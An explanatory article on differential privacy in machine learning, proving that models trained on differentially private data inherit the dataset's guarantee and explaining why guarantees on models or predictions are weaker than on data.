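# Why a model trained on differentially private data is itself differentially private, and where that argument stops

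## What differential privacy promises, and the points in a training pipeline where it can be applied

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical definition of what it means for a published result to protect the people whose data went into it. A procedure satisfies the definition if its output would have been nearly as likely had any one person's data been absent or different, which limits how much anyone can learn about that person from the output. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea, describing a trusted server that holds a sensitive database and adds random noise to the true answer of each query before returning it. Google has since used DP for traffic statistics, Apple for iPhone usage data, and the US Census Bureau for the redistricting figures from the 2020 census. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST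 published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, which gives advice on judging DP claims.

Developers of machine-learning models have also adopted the definition, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them to its users.

### From records to predictions

Suppose a health agency surveys people about drug use and wants a model that predicts, from age, region and occupation, who is likely to have used illegal drugs in the past week. Staff clean the completed questionnaires, which are the raw data, and arrange them into a training dataset. Each row holds one person's age, region and occupation (the features) and their yes/no answer about drug use (the label). Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step until its predictions fit the rows. The finished model is a file of numbers, which the agency can publish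 or keep on its own server. Anyone who submits a new age, region and occupation gets a prediction.

Information about a respondent can leak at any stage of this pipeline. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) list six places where an adversary might gain access to it: the raw data, the training dataset, the updates computed from one user's data, the partly trained models, the final parameters and the predictions. Ordinary security can protect the first four by restricting access to a few trusted staff. The final parameters and the predictions are harder to protect that way because normal use of a model may expose them to strangers, and the researchers consider DP most relevant there.

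### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output for release. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in the data of one privacy unit, meaning whatever counts as one record for the guarantee: a row, a document, or everything that one user contributed. A mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

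Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the mechanism's own random choices, so DP is a property of the mechanism. "DP dataset" is shorthand for a dataset that a DP mechanism produced. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped.

The number ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, so it is useless. Analysts who publish database statistics usually keep ε below 1, while in deep learning, according to Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, the usual limit is 10. Two values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Some authors define them as differing by the addition or removal of one record, others by the replacement of one, and the second definition gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε.

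The parameter δ is an allowance for failure. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" ε-DP. When δ > 0, the definition permits even a mechanism that exposes each person outright with probability δ, which would expose δn people on average in a dataset of n. Practitioners therefore choose δ well below 1/n. The common description of (ε, δ)-DP as "ε-DP with probability 1 − δ" is wrong, as Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. It describes a different, stricter property that further computation on the output can destroy.

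### What e^ε means for an attacker

Take an attacker who knows every record in the dataset except one and wants to find out whether that last person is in it. Researchers call this membership inference. Before the release the attacker puts the probability at p, so the odds are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule says that seeing the output multiplies those odds by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the output if the person is in, and that of the same output if the person is out. Pure ε-DP keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. The attacker's new probability is then at most

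p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

Kazan and colleagues prove that a mechanism is ε-DP if and only if this ceiling and the matching floor hold for every dataset, target and starting probability. For an attacker who starts at 50%, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the simpler ceiling 1/(1 + e^−ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence from a 10% suspicion | Highest confidence from a 50% suspicion |
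|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 52% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

Published models often have an ε as large as those in the lower rows. At ε = 10, the formula alone rules out almost nothing. However, it gives a worst-case bound, and a real attacker may fall far short of it if they lack the other records or if the mechanism leaks less than its bound allows. When ε is small, a small δ changes the result only a little. Kazan and colleagues show that with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, an attacker who starts at 50% still ends between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%.

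The guarantee does not depend on what else the attacker knows. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) puts this in Bayesian terms. Whatever outside knowledge attackers have, they reach nearly the same conclusions whether or not one person's data was included. DP still permits them to learn about that person from everyone else's data, and they may learn a good deal. If a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer that knows someone smokes will revise its view of that person's health, whether or not that person took part in the study.

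### Randomised response and composition

The simplest mechanism needs only a coin, and survey researchers have used it since the 1960s. Each respondent in the drug survey tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they write down the truth. If it lands tails, they toss again and write "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The agency receives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

A person who used drugs writes "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person who did not writes "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for "no", with the roles reversed. So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, about 1.10, with δ = 0. Neighbouring datasets here differ in one person's true answer, which the attacker is trying to learn. An attacker who thought it 50% likely that a respondent used drugs can raise that estimate to at most 75% after seeing a "yes". A "no" lowers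 it to 25%.

The agency can still estimate the total. If a share t of the population used drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + t/2, and the agency solves for t. Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* gives an example in which 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes" and the estimate is 30%. The agency can also change ε by changing how often people tell the truth. If they tell the truth a quarter of the time and otherwise answer at random, ε drops to ln(5/3), about 0.51; if they tell the truth three quarters of the time, it rises to ln 7, about 1.95.

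The coin flip hides only the respondent's answer, which is the label. Age, region and occupation stay in the dataset as the respondent gave them. A guarantee that covers only the label is called label DP.

Suppose the agency asks the same people the same question again, with fresh coin flips. An attacker who sees "yes" twice multiplies the odds by 3 each time, which raises the probability from 50% to 90%. The general rule, called basic composition, is that if k mechanisms run on the same raw data, and the i-th satisfies (εᵢ, δᵢ)-DP, then their outputs together satisfy (ε₁ + … + εₖ, δ₁ + … + δₖ)-DP. For two mechanisms with δ = 0, this holds because their random choices are independent, so the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, and the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. If a hospital releases a DP table at ε = 2 and later a DP model at ε = 3, both computed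 from the same patients' records, the two releases together have ε = 5.

Adding the ε values gives a valid bound, but a loose one when there are many small releases. For 100 mechanisms at ε = 0.1 each, the sum is 10. A tighter bound, called advanced composition, gives about 5.9 but adds 10⁻⁵ to δ. If each person's record is used by only one mechanism, the total ε is the largest of the individual values.

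### The local and the central model

Randomised response works in the local model, in which each person adds noise to their data before sharing it. For any two values a person's data could take, the probabilities of any given report must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. The agency never holds the true answers, so a thief who copies its files gets only the noisy ones.

In the central model, a trusted party collects the raw data and adds noise when it computes something for release. The standard tool for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The party works out the count's sensitivity, which is the largest change that one privacy unit can cause. In a survey, changing one person's answer changes the number of "yes" answers by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The party then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale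 of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε, so a smaller ε spreads the noise more widely. The scale does not depend on the size of the survey.

The two models differ greatly in accuracy at the same ε. With 1,000 respondents and ε = ln 3, the estimated number of drug users has a standard error of about 27 people with the coin tosses and 1.3 with the Laplace mechanism. With 100,000 respondents, the standard errors are about 274 and 1.3. The central model is more accurate, but it does not protect respondents from the agency itself or from anyone who breaks in, because its guarantee covers only what the mechanism releases. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues warn that the central model can be insufficient where insiders or data breaches are the main worry.

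### Three places for the noise

Noise can first enter the pipeline in the dataset, during training, or when the model makes predictions. The guarantee is then data-level, training-level or prediction-level, respectively.

Training-level protection is the most common. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Ordinary training repeatedly draws a small random batch of rows, computes each row's gradient (the change in the parameters that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that row), and moves the parameters by the average. One unusual row can produce a gradient of any size, so the sensitivity has no limit. DP-SGD therefore shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation that is a multiple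 of C, before taking the step. Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-DP with δ above zero, and for long lists of numbers such as gradients it can work with less noise than Laplace. Each training step is another mechanism run on the same raw data, so software tracks the total privacy loss with methods that give much tighter bounds than basic composition. These methods also account for the random batches, which reduce the privacy loss because most rows are not used in any one step.

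DP-SGD takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient for every row and much larger batches than usual, but developers can now use it to train fairly large language models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model that Google's Gemma team trained with DP from the first step, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Many developers reduce the computation by applying DP only when they fine-tune an existing model on private data. This does not protect anything the model had already memorised from its original training data.

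A data-level guarantee can come from noised records, as with the coin, or from synthetic ones. To make DP synthetic data, the holder of the raw data fits a generator under DP and then samples new records from it. For tables, the generator is often a statistical model built from noisy counts of how often values occur together, such as age group and region. For text, it can be a language model fine-tuned with DP-SGD, which then writes as many artificial documents as the holder wants. The noise is added during fitting, and sampling afterwards does not weaken the guarantee. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private. A generator fitted without DP can reproduce its training records almost word for word.

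Prediction-level protection adds noise to a model's answers and leaves the model itself unprotected. For example, the operator might split the training data into separate parts, train an ordinary model on each, and answer every query with a noisy vote among the models. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the operator has to limit the number of answers and keep the models secret.

The data-level guarantee is the hardest of the three to achieve with useful results, because the noise has to protect against every possible use of the dataset, including reading it row by row. In return, the agency could give its DP dataset to a contractor who knows nothing about differential privacy, and the contractor could train a neural network on it with ordinary software, without clipping or added noise. The contractor's model would still depend on the respondents' answers, through the noised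 dataset. What privacy guarantee, if any, does that model have?

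## The proof that training on a private dataset costs no further privacy

The contractor's model has the same guarantee as the dataset. If the agency's mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, then running the mechanism and training a model on its output also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, with the same privacy unit. In the drug survey, where the coin tosses protect only the answer, the model has label DP with ε = ln 3, regardless of which network the contractor chose or how long the training lasted. Researchers call this property post-processing, and they say that a privacy definition with this property is closed under post-processing.

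### The theorem and its proof

Let M be an (ε, δ)-DP mechanism, and let g be any deterministic or randomised procedure that takes M's output and has no other access to the raw data. Then the combined mechanism, which turns raw data D into g(M(D)), is also (ε, δ)-DP. *DP-MIND* (2026) gives the theorem in this form and presents a system for asking an outside language model questions about a long private document. In that system, g is whatever the outside model computes from the noised text. In the contractor's case, g is the entire training run, and M's output is everything the contractor received, including the features that the agency left unchanged.

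Take a training run with no randomness of its own to begin with. The contractor fixes the initial weights, the order of the rows and the number of epochs (passes through the data) in advance, so each dataset leads to exactly one model. Choose any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible models. For example, S could contain every model that answers "yes" for a 34-year-old nurse from the north. Now let T be the set of all DP datasets from which this training run produces a model in S:

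T = {r : g(r) ∈ S}.

Mathematicians call T the preimage of S. The trained model is in S exactly when the dataset is in T, so the two events have the same probability, and

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The middle line applies the definition of DP to the set T. The other two lines only rewrite an event in an equivalent form. Nobody could write T down for a large neural network, but the proof doesn't require it, because the definition's bound holds for every set of outputs, including T.

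The proof doesn't depend on the number of epochs or the size of the network. Unlike the steps of DP-SGD, the contractor's steps use only the DP dataset, so a thousand epochs can be treated as one function g, just as a single epoch can.

Real training does involve chance, since software usually draws the initial weights and the order of the rows at random. Let ω stand for the random seed that determines all these choices, and write g_ω for the training run with that seed. For each fixed ω, g_ω is deterministic and the proof above applies to it. The probability for the randomised run is the average of these cases, weighted by how likely each seed is:

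Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Σ_ω Pr[ω] · Pr[g_ω(M(D)) ∈ S]

≤ Σ_ω Pr[ω] · (e^ε · Pr[g_ω(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ)

= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The weights sum to 1, so averaging leaves δ as it was.

The theorem also covers more than a single model. The contractor can train a thousand networks, compare them on part of the noised data and publish them all with the training logs, because the whole package is still a function of the DP dataset. If a hospital releases a DP table at ε = 2 and a hundred teams train models on it, the hundred models together are still DP at ε = 2, even if the teams pool everything they have. The ε values would add up only if each team ran its own mechanism on the patients' records. The same reasoning covers anything done to a model afterwards, such as compressing it, training a second model on its answers or letting strangers query it.

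Training-level protection also depends on the theorem. In DP-SGD, the mechanism outputs the noised sum of gradients, and the parameter update is computed from that output. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025) point out in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* that many DP algorithms share this design, in which a simple mechanism releases an intermediate quantity and the algorithm derives everything else from it without further attention to privacy.

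### What the proof assumes

*An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility* (Kifer and Lin, 2012) gives two conditions on g. g may use the sensitive data only through the mechanism's output, and its randomness must be independent of both the data and the mechanism's randomness. The proof shows what goes wrong when either condition fails.

If g uses the raw data, it is a different function for D′ than for D, and the set T changes with it. The middle line would then have to compare the probabilities of two different sets, and DP gives no bound for that. This happens, for example, when the contractor chooses between finished models by testing them on the original questionnaires. Using other data does not weaken the guarantee, as long as that data would have been the same whether the raw data was D or D′. The contractor can start from a network that someone else trained on public text,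 because that network is part of g.

The mechanism's noise must stay secret for a similar reason. Suppose the agency records how each respondent's first coin landed and the contractor obtains the record. Every respondent whose first coin landed heads wrote down the truth, so the contractor knows about half the true answers for certain. In an extreme case, the mechanism takes a single secret bit and flips it if a random key bit is 1. The result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so ε = 0, but anyone with the key can undo the flip and read the secret.

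The training seed ω must be independent of that noise because the proof fixes ω and then relies on M still being random. If the same seed is used for both the coin tosses and the training run, fixing ω also fixes every toss, and M(D) becomes a single known dataset. A seed computed from the raw file, such as a checksum, also fails because it carries information about the raw data into g.

If the seed ω is independent, the contractor can publish it with the model, because the pair is another randomised function of the DP dataset and the theorem covers it. Publishing the seed of the noise would destroy the guarantee. Researchers often release their seeds to let others reproduce a result, so a pipeline that uses one seed for both the noise and the training can easily lose the protection without anyone noticing.

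The theorem holds however much computing power an attacker has. Analysing the model for years is still a computation on M's output, so the bound applies. Kifer and Lin point out that decryption is also a computation on an output, so a privacy definition that is closed under post-processing and accepts an encrypted database must also accept the unencrypted one. DP's protection doesn't depend on a key or on the difficulty of breaking a cipher.

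### A majority vote among three people

In a small example of the theorem, three people each have a true label of 0 or 1 and report it by randomised response, as in the drug survey, so each report is true with probability 3/4. The contractor trains a model that ignores the features and always predicts the most common label in the noised data.

To compare the true labels (1, 1, 1) with the neighbouring labels (1, 1, 0), the table lists the eight noised datasets that the contractor could receive.

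| Noised labels | Probability if the truth is (1, 1, 1) | Probability if the truth is (1, 1, 0) | Model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/64 | 3/64 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3/64 | 1/64 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3/64 | 9/64 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3/64 | 9/64 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 9/64 | 3/64 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 9/64 | 3/64 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 9/64 | 27/64 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 27/64 | 9/64 | 1 |

In every row the two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, which is e^ε for the dataset. The first four rows are the preimage of the prediction 0. Adding up their probabilities shows that the model predicts 0 with probability 10/64 ≈ 0.156 if the truth is (1, 1, 1) and 22/64 ≈ 0.344 if it is (1, 1, 0). The ratio is 2.2, and no other neighbouring pair gives a larger one, so the model's actual ε is ln 2.2 ≈ 0.79, below the inherited bound of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

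The ratio falls because the model gives the same prediction for rows that favor different values of the third person's label. Three of the first four rows are three times as likely when that label is 0, but the row 0, 0, 1 is three times as likely when it is 1. Without that row, the totals would be 7/64 and 21/64, and the ratio would still be 3. An attacker who knows the first two labels and is 50% sure that the third is 0 becomes 69% sure after seeing the model predict 0, compared with 75% sure after seeing a 0 in the third place of the noised dataset.

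Other training methods reach the bound. Suppose the contractor trains a network large enough to fit every row exactly, and the attacker enters the third person's age, region and occupation. The network returns the third noised label, which is 0 with probability 1/4 in one case and 3/4 in the other. The ratio is again 3, so no smaller ε holds for all training procedures. Memorising the training data causes no further privacy loss here because the labels are already noised.

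Randomness in training can reduce the leak further. Suppose the contractor picks one of the three people at random and always predicts that person's noised label. If the pick is person 1 or 2, the model is equally likely to predict 0 under both sets of true labels. If it is person 3, the probability of predicting 0 is 1/4 under one set and 3/4 under the other. Averaged over the three possible picks, the probabilities are 1/4 and 5/12, a ratio of 1.67. If the contractor also reveals who was picked, an attacker can look only at cases where it was person 3, and the ratio returns to its maximum of 3.

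### Why a computation cannot help the attacker

These figures are an example of a general result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. When the same computation is run on samples from two probability distributions, the results are never easier to tell apart than the original samples were. The inequality holds for many measures of how far apart two distributions are, two of which matter for DP claims about models.

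The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under D and its probability under D′. Pure DP limits the largest possible loss. Software that tracks privacy over many training steps often uses the Rényi divergence instead, which takes a kind of average over all outputs. For two distributions P and Q and a number α > 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

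where E_Q means the average over outputs drawn from Q. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and a larger α gives more weight to the outputs with the highest ratios. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove that D_α(g(P)‖g(Q)) ≤ D_α(P‖Q) for every function g.

Bun and Steinke's proof uses the same arithmetic as the majority vote. When g merges several datasets into one model, the probability ratio for that model is the average of the datasets' ratios, weighted by their probabilities under Q. Let P be the distribution for the true labels (1, 1, 0) and Q the one for (1, 1, 1). The four datasets that lead to the prediction 0 have ratios 3, 1/3, 3 and 3, with weights 1/10, 3/10, 3/10 and 3/10, so their average is 2.2. Raising to the power α is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the power of an average is at most the average of the powers. With α = 2, the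 square of 2.2 is 4.84, while the average of the four squares is 6.33. Doing this for both predictions gives a divergence of about 0.24 for the model, compared with 0.85 for the dataset. For a randomised g, Bun and Steinke use another property of the divergence, which is that when pairs of distributions are mixed in the same proportions, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the largest divergence among the pairs.

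Bun and Steinke define zero-concentrated DP, a variant of DP that uses a single number ρ to bound the Rényi divergence by ρα for every α. If a dataset satisfies it with ρ = 0.1, so does every model trained on the dataset. Their conversion rule, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives ε ≈ 2.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶, whether the owner converts the guarantee before or after training.

The hypothesis-testing version needs almost no calculation. The attacker sees one output and must decide between D and D′. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it wrongly reports D′, and its hit rate is how often it correctly reports D′. The definition called f-DP limits the hit rate for each false-alarm rate, and f is the curve that describes this limit. Suppose the attacker has only g's output. Any test on that output is also a test on the DP dataset, because someone holding the dataset could run g and then apply the test. The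 dataset's holder therefore has every test the attacker has, and usually more.

In the three-person case, an attacker who reports "the third label is 0" whenever the model predicts 0 has a false-alarm rate of 15.6% and a hit rate of 34.4%. An attacker who sees the noised dataset can reach a hit rate of 46.9% at the same false-alarm rate, a ratio of three to one. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) interprets the main versions of DP in both frequentist and Bayesian terms to explain the guarantees for the 2020 US census.

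### Privacy definitions without this property

The proof worked because the definition of DP places the same limit on every set of outputs. Under some definitions of privacy that don't do this, a computation that never touches the raw data can turn an output that meets the definition into one that doesn't. Kifer and Lin therefore treat closure under post-processing as an axiom that any reasonable definition should satisfy. If a definition lets an agency publish the number of people in New York and the number in New Jersey, it should also let the agency publish the total. They found that most definitions in the literature violated the axiom, and most of the rest were variations of DP.

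Processing a table can break k-anonymity, an older standard for publishing tables. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of identifying attributes in it, such as age band and region, occurs in at least k rows. For example, a table of four people, two aged 30–39 in the north and two aged 40–49 in the south, is 2-anonymous. If we replace each person's age band and region with a fresh random number, as Kifer and Lin suggest, every row becomes unique, so the new table isn't 2-anonymous, although it reveals less than the old one.

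That failure is harmless, but others expose people. Suppose a table has two rows, every respondent lives in the north or the south, and the agency replaces both regions with stars only when they differ. The table published with two stars is 2-anonymous, but anyone who knows the rule can work out that one respondent lives in the north and the other in the south. A neighbour who knows where one of them lives then knows where the other does. k-anonymity hardly applies to a model, since its weights have no rows to count, so a contractor who trained a model on a k-anonymous table can't claim that the model is k-anonymous.

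Probabilistic DP is the stricter property that people often confuse with (ε, δ)-DP. It requires that the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Kifer and Lin give a mechanism with two possible inputs and four possible outputs:

| Output | Probability for input 0 | Probability for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

With ε = ln 2, an output's probabilities under the two inputs may differ by a factor of at most 2. Outputs A and B stay within that limit. C and D exceed it, since each reveals the input completely, but each occurs with a probability of only 0.01, so the mechanism satisfies probabilistic DP with δ = 0.01. If B and D are merged into a single output E, then E has probability 0.10 for input 0 and 0.21 for input 1. The ratio is 2.1, slightly over the limit, so the merge raises the required δ from 0.01 to 0.21.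 Räisä and colleagues describe a similar counterexample from a 2018 paper by Meiser, in which the computation combines two of four outputs.

Probabilistic DP fails here because it counts the whole probability of any output that exceeds the limit, however slightly. The δ in (ε, δ)-DP counts only the excess. Before the merger, the excess comes from D alone and equals 0.01. Afterwards it is 0.21 − 2 × 0.10, also 0.01, so the merged mechanism satisfies (ln 2, 0.01)-DP as the original did.

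Someone who receives a dataset with a probabilistic guarantee should therefore restate it as (ε, δ)-DP before making any claim about a model. Probabilistic DP implies (ε, δ)-DP with the same ε and δ, but the converse generally requires weaker parameters. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) shows that under (ε, δ)-DP the privacy loss exceeds 2ε with probability at most δ/(1 − e^−ε). For a model with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the loss exceeds 2 with probability at most about 1.6 in a million. The same statement with 1 in place of 2 may be false.

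Saeidian and colleagues show that the problem isn't unique to DP. They study pointwise maximal leakage, a measure based on the largest factor by which an output can raise the probability of any value of a secret. In one of their examples, the secret has four equally likely values, and 90% of the time this factor is at most 10/9. After a function merges the outputs in pairs, the factor is always 6/5. They fix this by calculating the failure probability after the worst possible later computation instead of at the mechanism's own output. By definition, later computation then can't weaken the guarantee, but the exact failure probability can be difficult to calculate.

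A privacy definition can also fail to survive post-processing when it has no failure probability. In 2016 Dwork and Rothblum proposed the first version of concentrated DP, which limits the average privacy loss and, separately, how far the loss strays from that average. Bun and Steinke found a counterexample in which the post-processing is only rounding. A mechanism takes a secret that is either 1 or −1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of, for example, 1. Someone then reports 1 if the result is above 3, −1 if it is below −3, and 0 otherwise.

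The report is 0 about 98% of the time, and a 0 reveals nothing, so the average privacy loss falls from 2 to about 0.15. When the report is 1, the loss is about 6.6, which is much further from the new average than from the old one. The definition limits an exponential average of these distances, which in this example may be at most e⁸, or about 2,980. After the rounding it is about 8,700. The rounded result is no more revealing than the original, but it no longer satisfies the definition with the original parameters. Bun and Steinke report that no computation can worsen the parameters by more than a constant factor. Their version, zero-concentrated DP, measures the loss from zero instead of from its average and is closed under post-processing.

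The same question comes up for a newer, accuracy-first way of making synthetic data, in which the analyst starts with a lot of noise and reduces it until the result is accurate enough, so the final ε depends on the data. Räisä and colleagues generated synthetic data this way, stopping when a classifier trained on it did well enough on a private validation set. They also checked which definitions of privacy for this setting are closed under post-processing. The original definition is, and so is one based on the Rényi divergence. A probabilistic version from 2022 isn't, because it contains probabilistic DP as a special case. They left the question open for a fourth version, modelled on (ε, δ)-DP. Whether the privacy guarantee carries over to a model trained on such a dataset therefore depends on which definition the dataset's producer used.

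Closure under post-processing doesn't by itself make a definition protective. Kifer and Lin note that a definition which accepts every mechanism, including one that publishes the raw data, satisfies their axioms. *Differential privacy from axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) gives four requirements that together force a definition to resemble DP. Reordering the records or relabelling their values must not weaken privacy, a private algorithm must not reveal nearly the whole dataset, the privacy loss must grow more slowly than the number of analyses, and more data must allow proportionally stronger privacy. Closure under post-processing is not one of the four. Any algorithm that is private under a measure with these properties has an (ε, δ)-DP counterpart that solves the same statistical problems, although the counterpart may need far more data, in many cases roughly the square of the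 original sample size. This result doesn't make the original algorithm differentially private, so a model trained on a dataset released under the weaker measure has no DP guarantee to inherit.

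## Why a guarantee on the model is weaker than a guarantee on the data

By the post-processing theorem, if a dataset is private, so is every model trained on it, and if a model is private, so are all its predictions. The ε, δ and privacy unit stay the same at both steps. Neither step works in reverse. A private model can come from unprotected records, and private predictions can come from a model that has memorised its training data.

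### The same coin in three places

In the earlier example, three people each had a true label of 0 or 1, and the contractor saw only noised labels. Suppose instead that the agency stores the true labels, computes their majority and flips the result with probability 1/4. The model is this single label, which it predicts for everyone.

If changing one person's label doesn't change the majority, the model's behaviour stays the same. If it reverses the majority, the probability that the model predicts 0 moves from 1/4 to 3/4, or back. The largest ratio between these probabilities is 3, so the model has ε = ln 3, the same as the dataset of noised labels. Suppose an attacker knows that the first two labels are 1 and 0, and thinks the third is equally likely to be either. After looking at the model once, the attacker becomes 75% sure of the third label.

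However, anyone who reads the agency's stored labels learns all three with certainty. No finite ε holds for that file, because the probability that the third label is 0 is 1 for one set of true labels and 0 for the other. If the agency had stored noised labels, the same reader could have been at most 75% certain.

The agency can also wait to add the noise until it answers questions. It saves the exact majority as its model, keeps the model on a server and randomizes each answer independently, so that each is wrong with probability 1/4. A single answer has ε = ln 3. But someone who copies the model file gets the exact majority, and if they know that the first two labels are 1 and 0, they can work out the third. Someone who can only query the server can ask eleven times and take the most common answer, which matches the true majority about 97% of the time. The total ε for eleven answers is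 about 12.

The table shows how sure an attacker can become of one person's label after starting at 50% and knowing the other two.

| Where the coin acts | From one prediction | From the model file | From the stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each label, before storage | 69% | 69% | 75% |
| On the majority, before the agency saves the model | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| On each answer | 75% | 100% | 100% |

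All three designs use the same coin and have ε = ln 3 at the step where they apply it. A model-level guarantee is weaker because it covers fewer outputs, even when its ε is the same.

### Which outputs outsiders can see

In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues label six places where an adversary might gain access to a machine-learning pipeline and describe when each becomes a concern.

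| Boundary | What an outsider sees | When this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Raw data | Someone gets into the original records |
| B2 | Training dataset | The owner releases it for a machine-learning competition |
| B3 | Updates from one user | Devices send them unencrypted, or an adversary sees inside the training process |
| B4 | Partly trained models or summed gradients | Developers send them to users' devices during federated learning, in which the devices do part of the training |
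| B5 | Final parameters | Developers publish the model or install it on phones |
| B6 | Predictions | A public website or app uses the model |

By the post-processing theorem, a guarantee at one boundary also covers the later ones. For example, the usual analysis of DP-SGD treats the whole sequence of noised gradients as the output, which puts the guarantee at B4, even though most developers who use it care about the final model at B5. They could therefore publish every checkpoint without any additional privacy loss. The guarantee on the agency's flipped majority doesn't cover the step before the flip, when the exact majority briefly exists, so anyone who sees it then bypasses the protection.

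According to the same guide, where the developer should add noise depends on what outsiders can see. If they see only predictions, the developer can add noise to the predictions but must limit how many to give out. If they see the weights, the developer must add noise during training or earlier. If they see the training data, the data must already contain the noise.

In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues rank DP synthetic data as the strongest of the three options, followed by DP training, and call DP prediction the "weakest".

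The stronger guarantee is the one on whichever was computed first, and that is not always the data. When a company fine-tunes a language model with DP-SGD and samples synthetic documents from it, the model comes first. The documents inherit its guarantee, and so does any model trained on them. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues point out that the documents give an attacker less to work with than the generator does, because the company can delete the generator or lock it away so that nobody can query it for memorised text. The original messages used for fine-tuning still have no protection themselves.

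*A Survey of Data Security* (Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason why training-level protection is weaker, which is correct for an attacker who can read the training data but misleading for one who sees only the model. The survey states that noise in the gradients or the loss function resists membership inference but may not be enough against attribute inference, in which an attacker tries to learn a person's sensitive details, because the noise is not in the data. If the definition of DP allows replacing a record, two datasets that differ in one person's diagnosis are neighbouring, so ε limits what the model reveals about the diagnosis as well as about membership. If the definition allows only adding or removing a record, a replacement counts as two changes and the limit is 2ε. The attacker may still guess the diagnosis from patterns across the population, but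 DP at the data level permits that too.

### Private predictions from an unprotected model

*Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formally defines a prediction-level guarantee. The mechanism is an interface that can access the raw data and answer questions, and its output is the whole exchange of questions and answers. The interface is (ε, δ)-DP if this exchange satisfies the definition for every questioning strategy, including those that choose each question based on earlier answers. A DP model meets this requirement for any number of questions, by post-processing.

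Hiding an ordinary model behind an interface does not meet this guarantee. Dwork and Feldman cite attacks in which other researchers used only the answers from Amazon's and Google's prediction services to infer whether particular records had been in the training data. The interface therefore has to add noise, for example through the noisy vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. In the simplest case, where some rule in the chosen class labels every record correctly, the number of models needed grows only in proportion to ln(1/α)/ε, where α is the error the operator will tolerate.

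As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes, the guarantee limits how many answers a service can give. This restriction is severe for a language model, which makes a new prediction for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

Operators can get around the limit by using private predictions to train a new private model. Roy and colleagues describe a method called PATE, in which the voting models act as "teachers" and the operator uses their noisy votes to label public records. A "student" model then learns from these labeled records. The student inherits the guarantee of the votes and can answer any number of questions. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) does something similar under a different definition of privacy, which limits an attacker's success rate. However, the teachers are still ordinary models trained on the raw records, so the guarantee does not cover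 a thief who copies them.

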